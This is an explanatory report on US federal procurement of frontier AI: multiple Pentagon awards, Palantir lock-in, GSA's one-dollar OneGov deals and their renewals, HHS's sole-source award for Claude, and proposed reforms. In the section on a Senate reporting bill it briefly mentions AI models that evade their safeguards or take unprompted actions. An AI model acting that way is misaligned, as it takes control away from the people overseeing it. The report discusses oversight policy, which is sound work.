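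One large award gave every losing company more reason to sue, so a contract that officials defended as the simple choice became very slow. With four winners, the companies had much less to sue over. This is a good argument for multiple awards in frontier AI. The Pentagon's four prototype awards in 2025 drew no comparable court fight, but they were also worth only about $2 million each at first, which gave companies less reason to sue.

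A contract with four suppliers gives an office a choice mainly when it places a new order. Once the office has built a system on one company's cloud, it may not be able to leave, even if other companies hold the same contract. Toh and Mullins link to a report about a custom cloud that the Navy couldn't move off Microsoft's Azure without rebuilding. The same could happen with AI models, so that each command depended on one supplier while the Pentagon as a whole had eight for classified networks.

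### Does the dependence move to the platform?

An integrator can solve this problem by putting several models behind one platform. In March, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said the company's products were integrated with Anthropic's and would probably work with other models in the future, according to Bloomberg's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026). By October, Sankar said, the Pentagon was using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as models that anyone can download, such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and application developers could choose among them.

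Michael's account suggests that the platform made it easier to replace Claude. The Palantir work switched months before the rest, even though some of it needed rebuilding. Palantir could change its software once for all its users, while other offices had to replace Claude piece by piece.

But the military now needs Palantir more than it needs any one model. According to Toh and Mullins, Palantir owns Maven Smart System and licenses it to the military, although taxpayers paid to develop it. The platform holds data from military sensors and commercial data brokers, and the tools that turn those data into targeting recommendations. A Pentagon official said in September that more than 100,000 personnel use it. Palantir's Maven-related contracts could be worth more than $1 billion.

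Suppose, again with invented figures, that changing the model inside a platform costs $2 million, replacing the platform costs $50 million, and the platform has five years of use left. Under the rule, the model's maker can add at most $400,000 a year to its price, while the integrator can add up to $10 million. An integrator that makes models easy to exchange weakens the AI companies' bargaining position and can keep some of the benefit. The agency gains too, but mostly if it could also leave the integrator.

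The military has changed its main partner on Maven before. Google withdrew in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested, and Palantir quickly took over its contract. But that was about a year after the program began, when there was much less to move to a new supplier.

The Army has since committed itself more deeply. In the summer of 2025 it signed an enterprise agreement with Palantir that combines 75 existing contracts and allows, but does not require, up to $10 billion in spending over ten years. The Army presented the agreement as a way to get volume discounts, avoid reseller fees and buy software faster. These are real advantages. Prices fixed in advance would also stop Palantir from charging the extra amount that the rule allows, at least for products the agreement covers. The risk is that ordering under the agreement becomes so much easier than running a new competition that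 offices stop looking at alternatives, and the cost of leaving keeps growing until the agreement ends.

The British Ministry of Defence also gave Palantir a contract without a competition in December 2025. It was worth about £240 million, roughly three times the value of an agreement they signed in 2022. British law allows direct awards like this when a new supplier's product would be incompatible with the existing one and would cause disproportionate technical difficulties. Renewing a data platform that staff already depend on could fit this exception well.

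US law has a similar provision. An agency can treat a follow-on contract for highly specialized equipment as having only one possible source if switching suppliers would duplicate costs that competition is unlikely to recover. This makes sense for a half-built warship, but an agency buying software can let its switching costs grow, perhaps by failing to secure its data rights at the start, and later use those costs as a lawful reason not to invite other bids.

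## How do civilian agencies buy frontier AI, and what happens when one-dollar deals end?

Civilian agencies also faced switching costs in autumn 2026, when deals that had given them ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for a dollar or less began to expire. GSA had negotiated the deals in 2025 under the OneGov program. The deals made it very easy for agencies to start using frontier AI, but the announcements did not include the price of continuing after they expired.

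### How OneGov works

Agencies used to negotiate separately for the same software and often paid different prices for it. Under OneGov, GSA negotiates a price and terms with the software's maker, and any agency can then buy on those terms from the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's catalogue. The program implements an executive order on consolidating procurement that President Trump signed in March 2025.

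To join OneGov, a company submits a promotional offer and must be able to maintain a schedule contract, according to GSA's *OneGov IT*. GSA settles terms with each company separately, so AI developers never bid against one another to meet common requirements. GSA says the agreements come from "competitive, FAR-based processes" and that agencies must still follow the schedule's ordering rules, which include getting quotes and documenting the choice. It also acknowledges that reduced competition is among the most common concerns about OneGov.

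The ordering rules had little effect on purchases of about a dollar. The FAR generally lets an agency make very small purchases without seeking competing quotes. An agency could have ordered ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for $2.89 in total, so it had no need to compare them. Resellers also couldn't compete over the $1 price for Claude, because that price was available only on the schedule of one distributor, Carahsoft.

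There is a good argument for skipping the comparison at this stage. Laura Stanton, acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, said agencies wanted to try new tools before committing to a lengthy procurement. A large department could give staff two rival chatbots and see which they preferred, which it could not have done under a single award.

OneGov did not require anyone to judge whether the models were safe for an agency's work. GSA kept Grok off its own USAi platform, largely because of safety concerns, but agencies could order Grok from the catalogue for 42 cents. A catalogue listing shows that GSA agreed on a price with the seller. GSA's buying guide leaves agencies to test a product with a small group of users, and requires cloud services to have FedRAMP security authorization or be getting it.

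### The offers and their end dates

OpenAI went first, in August 2025, offering ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency for a year. GSA (2025) announced days later that Anthropic would charge the same and offer Claude to all three branches of government. Google then offered Gemini for 47 cents per agency, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration strikes deal with Google to use AI platform*. In September xAI offered Grok for 42 cents, with the longest term of the four, 18 months. The companies were competing for users, and the prices were mostly publicity, since the differences between them were too small to affect an agency's choice.

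GSA's website at one point listed ChatGPT at "$1 per User", which would have come to tens of thousands of dollars for a large department. But a GSA spokesperson said $1 covered everyone in the agency, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. ChatGPT Enterprise had previously cost $191 per user per year on the schedule, or $191,000 a year for an agency with 1,000 users.

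| Company | 2025 price | First end date | Extended to | Price in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | August 2026 | 30 September 2026 | 50% off usage until December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 | 10 August 2026 | 30 September, then 31 October 2026 | 40% off usage until January 2029 |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | During 2026 (accounts differ on the month) | 15 November 2026, then 28 February 2027 | $0.47 per agency |
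| xAI | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 | Not extended | $0.42 per agency |

The November prices come from GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list that uses "SI" (super intelligence) to mean AI. Some of the extensions came very late, which left agencies with little information for planning their annual budgets. Google's offer expired on Sunday 15 November, and GSA's website showed the new date two days later (Will 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

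### What agencies pay now

OpenAI's new agreement took effect on 1 October 2026 and runs for 27 months. Agencies pay half the list price per token, the short chunk of text by which AI companies measure use. The agreement requires no minimum order or spending commitment, and state, local and tribal governments can buy on the same terms. Anthropic's renewal followed on 27 October, four days before its $1 offer ran out. It works in much the same way but with a smaller discount, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026).

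The price increase varies by agency because the bill now depends on how much staff use the tool. Before OneGov, agencies could buy a subscription at a schedule price of $191 per person per year. With the new deal's 50% discount, an agency pays OpenAI the same amount if its users average $382 of tokens each per year at list prices, or about $32 a month. The new deal is cheaper than the old subscription below that level of use and more expensive above it.

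Averages can mislead because a few people may account for most of the bill. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency has 1,000 users. Nine hundred of them each use $100 of tokens a year at list prices, and the other 100, mostly programmers running agents, each use $5,000. The agency pays $295,000 after the discount, and the 100 heavy users account for about 85% of it. With only 50 heavy users, it would pay $172,500. The agency may not know how much it will owe until the year is well under way.

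Analysts at the research firm Gartner have warned that usage-based pricing makes costs hard to predict, partly because vendors are not open about how they count tokens. A Forrester analyst made the point about heavy users. GSA advises agencies to set usage limits and review consumption reports regularly, but a strict limit most restricts the people who get the most use out of the tool.

GSA's USAi platform, which had been free, now also charges agencies a platform fee plus the cost of the models they use. An official said GSA would pass on its OneGov discounts and handle purchasing and testing for agencies, according to FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026). The service may be worth the fee, especially for a small agency that can't test models itself, and it would let staff change models without a new purchase.

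### Did the low prices trap agencies?

The FAR uses the term "buying-in" for selling cheaply at first and recovering the loss later. Officials traditionally guard against this by securing a price commitment that covers as much of the expected program as practical. GSA's 2025 offers instead mostly set a very low price for about a year, with no announced price after that. Carahsoft's page for Gemini said only that customers would have to renew at a per-user price.

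Procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman warned in March that agencies' bargaining power would "not survive renewal", and urged them to secure better terms while they still had it. She thinks the lock-in is mainly behavioural, because people keep their projects and habits in one tool and don't want to start again. She told a webinar she would "weep" if she had to destroy her own Claude account, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*. Staff who lose a tool they like may also turn to unapproved ones. In a Thomson Reuters study published in July, 27% of government professionals said they already used AI tools their organization hadn't approved.

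The renewals have so far been milder than this warning suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave large discounts and asked for no commitment, and Google kept its price at 47 cents. Competition among suppliers probably helped, as did GSA's position as a single negotiator for millions of staff. But the announced terms fix a percentage off list prices that the companies set. If newer models cost more per token, or use more tokens for the same task, an agency's bill can rise while its discount stays the same. A stronger test of the warning will come when the agreements end in late 2028 and early 2029, because staff will have built far more of their work around the models by then.

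An agency that moved its work from ChatGPT to Gemini in December would get nearly free use for about three months, too short a time to recover most switching costs. It would then face a new price with its work already dependent on Google.

### Health and Human Services keeps Claude

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) provides the clearest evidence of dependence. It gave its staff ChatGPT under OneGov in 2025 and added Claude across the department that December, according to FedScoop's *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide*. On 19 October 2026, with twelve days left on the $1 offer, HHS announced that it intended to give Anthropic a sole-source award to keep Claude running. It called this a temporary measure until it could hold a competition for several suppliers.

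FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026) reports that HHS said it needed chat, drafting, summaries, data analysis and administrative controls, and that only Claude could meet the need. "The capability is specific to one provider," the notice read, because the requirement was to continue the existing use of Claude. Tillipman called this a questionable use of sole-sourcing because the listed needs are fairly general chatbot services. She said it sounded like "this is going to be a pain, so let's just keep it going".

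Her criticism seems right on the narrow point. HHS also used ChatGPT, which offers most of the functions on that list, and OpenAI's new price had taken effect on 1 October. HHS had also begun moving Elsa, the Food and Drug Administration's chatbot, from Claude to Gemini after President Trump ordered agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's technology. But HHS defined its need as continuity, which only its existing supplier could provide.

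The department's position was more reasonable on timing. GSA did not announce its new Anthropic agreement until eight days after the notice, so HHS could have lost Claude at the end of the month with no replacement contract. A short bridge contract before a competition does much less harm than a long sole-source contract. But officials had known for a year that the $1 price would end, and agencies can't legally use poor planning as a reason to skip competition. If HHS had run its competition over the summer, it would not have needed the bridge.

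A catalogue price also doesn't guarantee supply. After the February order, GSA stopped offering Anthropic's models in its own services and in the catalogue. It restored them on 3 April, after a court suspended the order, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, an update from the law firm Wiley.

### Did the deals save $1.4 billion?

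GSA says OneGov has saved the government about $1.68 billion, of which about $1.4 billion comes from AI agreements that gave some 3.5 million federal employees access to AI tools. GSA's September announcement gives the total but doesn't explain how the agency calculated it.

GSA most likely measured the saving against schedule prices from before the deals. At $191 per user, ChatGPT for 3.5 million people would have cost about $670 million a year. The claimed saving is $400 per employee, about twice the price of one subscription, so GSA may have counted two or more products per person or used higher list prices for some of them. The total may also include Microsoft's offer of a free first year of its Copilot assistant.

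Any such calculation assumes that agencies would otherwise have bought those subscriptions at full price, which they almost certainly wouldn't have. If they had bought ChatGPT for one employee in ten, the saving on that product would be about $67 million. Employees with access also don't necessarily use the tool. OpenAI reported over a million users across federal, state and local governments combined, far fewer than the 3.5 million federal employees behind GSA's figure.

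Actual spending was tiny. A GSA official said in May that agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI under OneGov. If all of those orders were at the promotional prices, the government paid little more than $100 in total. Agencies benefited by getting something valuable almost free, but $1.4 billion did not come out of anyone's budget.

The figure will mean even less under the new agreements if GSA keeps measuring savings against list prices. At 50% off, every dollar an agency spends on ChatGPT counts as a dollar saved, so reported savings would grow with spending. A better measure would compare what agencies pay with what similar large customers pay, and include the cost of switching suppliers.

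### What the White House requires

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, issued memorandum M-25-22 in April 2025. GSA cites it as a basis for the OneGov deals. The memo tells agencies to protect competition and to plan from the start for leaving a supplier. Contracts should cover data and model portability, knowledge transfer to a successor, clear licensing rights and transparent pricing. A vendor may not use an agency's non-public data to train commercial models without the agency's explicit consent. Agencies should test products before buying them where practical, and contracts should let them keep monitoring performance afterwards.

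M-25-22 exempts national security systems, and its requirements for new solicitations began around the start of October 2025, after GSA had announced all four frontier offers. Under the memorandum, each agency is supposed to negotiate to avoid lock-in, but GSA has the bargaining power, and agencies buying through OneGov largely accept the terms it has already settled.

In December 2025, OMB added requirements for agencies buying large language models in M-26-04, its memorandum on "unbiased AI". The memorandum implements Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed in July 2025. Agencies must require vendors to follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model should give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means its developer should not build partisan judgments into its answers. Agencies must also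 obtain basic documents, such as the vendor's usage policy and a summary of the model's capabilities and limits, and give users a way to report bad answers.

The documents would be useful to any buyer, and accuracy is sensible to require. Neutrality is much harder to put in a contract, because people disagree about whether an answer about immigration or race, for example, is neutral, and there is no agreed test. An official who disliked a model's answers could call them a breach, and under the executive order, a vendor whose contract ends for non-compliance should pay the cost of removing its system.

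### GSA's AI clause

OMB memoranda bind agencies but not vendors, so their requirements bind vendors only once they are written into contracts. On 6 March 2026, a week after the order against Anthropic, GSA published a draft clause that would have written many of those requirements into its contracts. Letson, Fuentes and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, described it as an attempt to set uniform AI rules across GSA's contracts. GSA planned to add the clause to every new and existing schedule contract in its next mass update, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). GSA first gave companies two weeks to comment, then extended the deadline to 3 April.

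The draft would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use AI systems for "any lawful" purpose, according to Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use-Rights Requirements* (2026). The Pentagon has a similar rule, but the draft would have covered much more ordinary work. Most civilian uses, such as drafting letters or summarizing reports, fall well within vendors' usage policies, so the term would matter mainly for agencies that investigate or police people. If an immigration agency wanted a model to build profiles from records it lawfully held, a vendor that bans surveillance could not rely on its usage policy to object. An irrevocable licence would presumably also prevent the vendor from withdrawing the model in response.

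The draft also covered data rights, disclosure, security and performance, according to Password Protected's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). These terms would have helped agencies such as FEMA, which lacked the data rights to share its AI damage assessments. Other terms required neutral outputs and favoured AI developed in the United States. The law firm Fox Rothschild advised contractors to prepare procedures for reporting incidents, separating and deleting government data, and documenting their systems.

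GSA delayed the clause and published a revised text on 17 June. The March draft applied to all AI, while the revision applies mainly to large language models, according to Holland & Knight (2026). OrangeSlices AI's *GSA Proposes New AI Rules for Government Contractors* explains that the clause takes effect when such a model processes government data. But the revision could cover more contracts than the draft, since GSA could add it to several government-wide contracts besides the schedule. A company that breaks it could lose its contract and have to pay to remove its system.

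The plan also included a preference for fixed prices, according to Washington Technology's *GSA is preparing an AI-specific acquisition reform rule* (2026). Three months later, GSA announced its usage-based deal with OpenAI. The deal fits that preference if a fixed price per token counts, but it wouldn't give agencies a predictable total cost.

Contractors told Nextgov that the revision was better but needed more work (Robles, 2026, *GSA’s draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms*). GSA had received more than 75 comments by the August deadline, many of them about who should be responsible for a model that someone else made (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir, whose platforms run other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for how those models behave. It asked GSA to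 withdraw the rule and argued that the agency lacked authority to make a government-wide rule.

Nvidia raised the reverse problem, that the developer of an open model may have no contract with the government and never see its data, so it can't accept duties that a contractor tries to pass down to it. Agencies might then be unable to use open models at all. That would work against the clause's purpose of protecting agencies, because an agency that can run a model on its own computers depends less on any one supplier.

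Both complaints are partly valid, but if GSA accepted both in full, no one would be responsible for the model. Palantir can't retrain another company's model, but it chooses which models to offer and can test them first. It can also control what happens to government data on its platform. A workable clause would give each company the duties it can carry out and let the agency decide whether an open model with no responsible developer is acceptable for the job.

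The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' group, similarly argued that contractors generally can't guarantee that a model is neutral, stop commercial providers from having people review content, or disclose a system's intermediate steps in as much detail as the clause requires. Its point about neutrality is persuasive, but its objection to disclosure is weaker, because an agency that can't see how a system reached an answer will struggle to find out why the answer was wrong. Some companies warned that they might sell to the government outside GSA's contracts.

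The clause is not yet binding. The June document is a request for comments that comes before formal rulemaking, according to BDO's *Proposed GSAR 552.239-7001*, although many lawyers and reporters call it a proposed rule. As of early December, GSA does not appear to have published a formal proposal. But GSA says its September agreement with OpenAI already incorporates the agency's "AI terms and conditions" to protect government data. The announcement doesn't list them, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI accepted the "any lawful" licence or only the data rules.

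## Which reforms are proposed, and does the evidence support them?

GSA's unfinished clause is one of many proposals to change how the government buys AI, and most of the others are in Congress. Some would add competition, testing or reporting, while others would remove rules so that agencies can buy faster. Both kinds depend on assumptions about how competition affects the buyer, and economists have tested some of those assumptions on other kinds of government purchases.

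### Does more competition get the government a better deal?

The Pentagon generally has to advertise contracts worth more than $25,000 but not smaller ones. Rodrigo Carril, Andres Gonzalez-Lira and Michael Walker used this cut-off in *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies* (2021) to measure the effects of advertising. Advertised contracts drew more bidders and had lower initial prices, but they ran over budget and finished late more often, mainly when the purchase was complex. The likely reason is that officials who invite firms directly can pick ones known to do good work, while an advertised contract may go to an unfamiliar firm with a low bid. The economists estimated that simple changes to the rule could save about 2% of contract spending, or $104 million a year.

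Federal IT contracts often draw only one bid. Karam Kang and Robert Miller's *Winning by Default* (2022) examines why, using a model fitted to data on federal IT and telecommunications contracts. In the model, an agency spends time and money to find each extra seller and then negotiates terms. The paper found that an extra bidder was worth little, because officials could already bargain away much of a seller's excess profit and because the sellers were fairly alike. A single bid therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agency was lazy or captured.

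Sabrina Howell, Jason Rathje, John Van Reenen and colleagues studied something closer to CDAO's open call in *Opening up Military Innovation* (2021). The Air Force's conventional research competitions for small businesses ask for a particular technology. In 2018 it added open ones, in which companies propose anything that might be useful. The economists compared companies that reviewers ranked just above and just below the cut-off for an award, since these should otherwise be much alike. Winning an open award made a company more likely to attract venture capital and to win military contracts outside the research program. Winning a conventional award had no measurable effect on either, though it made further awards from the same program more likely. The open competitions also attracted more newcomers.

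The first result, that advertising harmed complex purchases, probably applies in part to frontier AI. An agency can't easily write "gives reliable answers to intelligence analysts" into a contract, so a model is a complex purchase in the economists' sense. But advertising did harm by bringing in unfamiliar firms, and the few companies that make frontier models are all familiar. An agency can also try a model before buying it, which it can't do with a repair job. Letting more companies compete looks fairly safe if officials run those trials.

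Kang and Miller studied the products most similar to frontier AI, but their result depends on officials bargaining well, and every agency GAO reviewed was short of technical experts. Their model also covers only the price of the current contract. A second bidder might save an agency little this year but a lot at renewal, when the agency would otherwise be locked in to one supplier.

The Air Force result is the hardest to apply to the Pentagon's four big awards. A small government award can convince investors to back a startup, but OpenAI and Google don't need that help. The result better supports the other half of CDAO's 2025 call, which invited companies selling benchmarks, guardrails and monitoring software.

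These studies give Congress some evidence about price, delivery and new entrants. None of them measured safety, public disclosure or limits on use, so they give almost no evidence on the issues that the Anthropic dispute raised.

### Where the money goes

Dawson, Denford and Desouza report in *Federal AI Spending in 2026* that the money committed to federal AI contracts rose from $675 million in 2024 to $7.2 billion in 2026. The contracts' potential value grew even faster, from $4.6 billion to $91.8 billion, so the share committed fell from about 15% to 8%.

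The Pentagon held 1,319 of the 1,743 contracts in 2026 and 98.9% of the potential value. A reform that covered only civilian agencies would therefore miss nearly all of that value. The White House's purchasing memo, M-25-22, has that problem because it exempts national security systems.

The vendors with the most contract value include Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC. These are mostly integrators and service companies, and none is known for making a frontier model, so rules written only for model developers would leave out much of the market. Most vendors (87%) had only one or two contracts, which Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* treats as a sign that the government is still experimenting. Agencies reserved 12 contracts for small businesses owned by disabled veterans and one for a small business owned by women.

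### The Warren–Schmitt bill

Senators Elizabeth Warren and Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, introduced the Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act in December 2024. According to DefenseScoop (2024), Warren said that "all of our eggs are in one giant Silicon Valley basket", which she thought made the Pentagon's purchases more expensive and less secure. Schmitt cited resilience, interoperability and innovation. They reintroduced the bill in May 2025, this time with a House version from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Chris Deluzio and Republican Pat Fallon.

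The bill would require the Pentagon to hold a competitive award process each time it bought cloud computing, data infrastructure or a foundation model (a general-purpose model that others build on). According to DefenseScoop (2025), the requirement would cover vendors whose Pentagon contracts had totalled at least $50 million in any of the five previous fiscal years. The government would also keep exclusive rights to access and use its own data, and officials would have to lower barriers for small and nontraditional companies, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025). Two groups that campaign against concentrated corporate power, Economic Security Project Action and the Open Markets Institute, endorsed the bill.

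Congress has taken up parts of the proposal. The defense act for fiscal year 2026 includes its requirement for a Pentagon report on competition, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee added other sections to its fiscal 2027 defense bill, according to the office's *Executive Summary of the FY 27 NDAA*.

The weakest part of the bill is the phrase "competitive award process". The Pentagon could say it already uses one, since the federal database records all four of its 2025 frontier awards as "Competed". The bill would change little if a five-minute video and a private negotiation satisfy the requirement. If the requirement is stricter, officials may point out that advertising complex purchases more widely has led to delays and overruns.

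Supporters can fairly reply that the rules on data and switching suppliers would help the Pentagon however many companies bid. Because the duty to compete would cover "each" purchase, it might also have forced a new contest when OpenAI got access to classified networks through an amendment, if an amendment counts as a purchase.

How much the bill covers would depend on whether its $50 million test counts ceilings or commitments, and on how "procurement" is interpreted. OpenAI's frontier agreement would meet the test only if it counts ceilings. The text before Congress requires competition for "each procurement", but GAO doesn't treat OT agreements as procurement contracts, and judges disagree about how closely the agreements are connected to procurement. The Pentagon could argue that the bill leaves out the agreements it uses for frontier AI, so the sponsors would do well to name OTs explicitly.

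### Making vendors report problems

In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks (R-Indiana) and Kirsten Gillibrand (D-New York) proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. The bill would give the defense secretary 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

Those companies would tell the Pentagon how they secure their models, who can access the weights and the training, and when a model has evaded its safeguards or taken unprompted actions. Every 90 days they would certify that the information was still accurate and complete. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, and seven days to report a material vulnerability or worrying behaviour.

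The bill's two sponsors gave different reasons for it. Banks wants the Pentagon to be able to stop insiders and foreign spies from stealing American technology. Gillibrand said the Pentagon was deploying very powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails in place". The bill serves Banks's aim more directly, because information about a dangerous model doesn't require anyone to stop using it. For example, officials had warnings about Grok before the Pentagon approved it for classified systems.

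A company could also have good reason to keep quiet. The D.C. Circuit's September ruling allows the government to treat a supplier as a risk without showing bad intent, so a developer that reports its model evading a safeguard would be giving the government evidence against itself. The seven-day clock also starts only when the company itself finds that a problem is material. The best answer to both points is that the rules would make silence riskier too, because an executive who certified every three months that the file was complete would have to account for it if a whistleblower later showed that it wasn't. The rules would help most with events outsiders can't see, such as a theft of weights that might stay hidden for months, and less with public ones like Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025.

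Vincent describes the bill as covering "deals", which should include OTs if the text is equally broad. But the ceiling problem applies here too, because the four 2025 agreements would meet the $100 million test only if measured by their ceilings. The sponsors introduced the bill months after the armed services committees finished their 2027 defense bills, so it needs its own vote or a place in the final compromise.

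### The 2027 defense authorization bill

These reforms are most likely to become law through the defense authorization act, which Congress passes nearly every year. The House Armed Services Committee approved its 2027 version by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June 2026, MeriTalk reported. The Senate committee finished its version on 10 June and sent it to the full Senate on 15 June as *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). The watchdog group POGO has since called the bill "almost done", but no compromise text appears to be public, and negotiators may drop provisions that only one chamber supports.

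*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) compared the two versions of the bill in July. They have little in common on AI buying. Section 1637 of the Senate committee's version takes up the Warren–Schmitt idea. It would require a competitive process for buying AI models and cloud systems, protect the government's data rights, and aim to prevent lock-in. It would also stop vendors from using government data to train commercial models. The House version would set up a program for reporting and fixing AI incidents, let the Pentagon ban and remove certain AI platforms, and create a framework for deploying AI quickly.

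The most useful transparency proposal may be Section 817 of the Senate version, a short provision that would require the Pentagon to report OTs publicly in the same way as other contracts. A search of USAspending.gov might then find the four frontier agreements. Officials can object that an entry with a name and an amount reveals little. Existing OT records do contain doubtful details, and they omit the terms that people most want to see. But the proposal would cost little, cover every OT, and save reporters and rival companies from hunting through an obscure database.

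The Senate version also sets rules on autonomous weapons and military AI. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that human operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and that the military would keep records of how it selected targets. The text would also set testing criteria, create a repository of failures and near misses, and ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee's Republican majority accepted most of these provisions from a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons.

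Tillipman wants this kind of law in place of contract clauses, since it would bind the military whichever company supplied the model and however the Pentagon bought it. The text is less specific than rival Democratic proposals on domestic surveillance, the other issue in the Anthropic dispute. Gillibrand's separate bill, U.S. Congress' *S. 4656* (2026), would go further on nuclear weapons by also banning AI from targeting them.

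The case against the Senate rules is that the Pentagon can revise a policy much faster than Congress can amend a statute, and that its existing directive already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". The House version therefore calls for the Pentagon to update the directive itself. But President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive in June 2026, and the same ease of revision means a later rewrite could remove whatever that one adds. A more serious problem for the Senate plan is funding. It gives much of the testing to the Pentagon's independent operational test office, whose budget the administration has proposed cutting by two-thirds.

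### Should a model have to pass an independent test?

White House guidance says agencies "should" take certain steps when buying AI, according to GAO, but it only encourages them to test AI before awarding a contract. The proposed reform would require a model to pass an independent test before it could win a contract.

Congress took a partial step in the defense act for 2026. Section 1533 tells the Pentagon to develop a standard way to assess AI models already in use and guidelines for evaluating future ones, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*. The framework is due in June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. A model bought in early 2026 might well be obsolete by then. Major systems are those with at least 500 users a year, excluding systems used only for research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some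 of the most powerful systems, in the most consequential jobs, may have very few users. For example, the assessments could leave out a targeting tool that 40 officers use while covering a chatbot for travel forms.

The same act separately requires intelligence agencies to track how well their AI performs and to develop testing standards for models widely available to the public. Tech Policy Press calls this framework "threadbare" compared with the Biden White House's 2024 guidance.

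State governments offer some evidence on the effects of leaving testing out of contracts. In *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, Kim and Kesari (2026) classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. Of these, 77% were standard boilerplate, 5.3% dealt with transparency, 3.0% with cybersecurity and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. These counts don't show how well the systems worked, and one good testing clause may be more useful than ten vague ones. Their Michigan example is more informative. Between 2013 and 2015, a state system for detecting unemployment fraud wrongly accused more than 34,000 people, and the contract had no meaningful requirement for an independent audit. An audit would probably have caught the system's error rate, which they put at 93%, but the state would still have had to act on the finding.

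Kim and Kesari want states to sign shorter contracts and follow the rule "no test, no renewal". This would suit frontier AI better than a single test at the start, because models change so often and a renewal gives the buyer a second chance to insist on testing. But the rule works only if the agency can leave the vendor, and HHS's sole-source award to keep Claude running suggests how hard that may be.

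The strongest objection to mandatory testing is that nobody has agreed on what the test should be. A poor test would add months of delay, might give officials false confidence, and could favour the largest companies, which can afford to prepare. Kim and Kesari reply to the worry about delay by pointing to San José, where a city office approves low-risk AI requests quickly and requires an impact assessment and vendor documents only for high-risk ones. The Pentagon could similarly require independent tests for classified networks and targeting work but exempt office chatbots. There would still be no agreed test, but the government could concentrate on a few uses where officials can say what failure looks like.

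### Recording what went wrong

GAO made the most modest proposal. In April 2026 it recommended that the Pentagon, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and GSA each require staff to collect lessons from AI purchases, and all four agreed. The White House has told agencies to share such knowledge through an online repository that GSA is developing. Officials at the four agencies said they weren't ready to contribute.

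The recommended database of lessons from AI purchases would let an agency copy a data-rights clause that worked elsewhere or avoid another agency's mistake. FEMA's staff, for example, might have asked for the right to share their damage assessments if they had read about another agency that forgot to. The database would also cover other transactions (OTs), since the recommendation concerns AI purchases generally. However, staff might not read the entries, and they are unlikely to record their own failures candidly where the whole government can search for them. Nor would the database help when an agency already knows a lesson and ignores it. But it would cost little, and without records GAO can't find out whether one buying route works better than another.

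### Contract terms that make it easier to leave

Ramsay Eyre's *Promoting Competition in Federal AI Procurement*, written while the Biden administration was drafting its AI guidance, proposed a fuller list of terms to prevent vendor lock-in. Agencies would use several cloud providers and ban the fees that providers charge customers for moving data out. Vendors would have to keep government data separate from other data, use it only for the contracted service, and return it. Cloud companies that also develop AI would have to treat an agency's own model builders no worse than their in-house teams. An agency could write most of these terms into its next contract without waiting for Congress.

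Eyre answers two objections. The first is that a rule on how a company treats other customers governs its business rather than its product, so it is hard to enforce in a single contract. Eyre replies that fair treatment is part of getting the government a good deal. The second objection is that contract terms bind only the winner. Eyre argues that if every bidder has to promise the same thing, the promise may become standard across the industry. This seems optimistic for the frontier companies, which have many other customers. Some companies have already warned that they might sell outside GSA's contracts because of its attempt to write a common AI clause.

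These terms also address only part of the cost of switching. A ban on exit fees wouldn't directly reduce what an agency spends on rewriting prompts, security approval or training. A right to keep prompts, test sets and labelled data would cut some of the rewriting. The cost of security approval would fall only if the agency had already approved a second model.

The 2027 defense bill would instead use "government purpose rights", which let the government share technical data and software with other contractors for its own work. Field reports that the House version would apply them by default to a contract, subcontract "or other agreement", unless the company proves otherwise. That wording might cover OTs. The Senate's version covers only noncommercial products, so it probably wouldn't apply to a model that is also sold to the public. AI developers will dislike the House text because they fear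 losing control of a model that cost them billions. A company that built its model with its own money could presumably prove that the default doesn't apply.

### The case for buying faster with fewer rules

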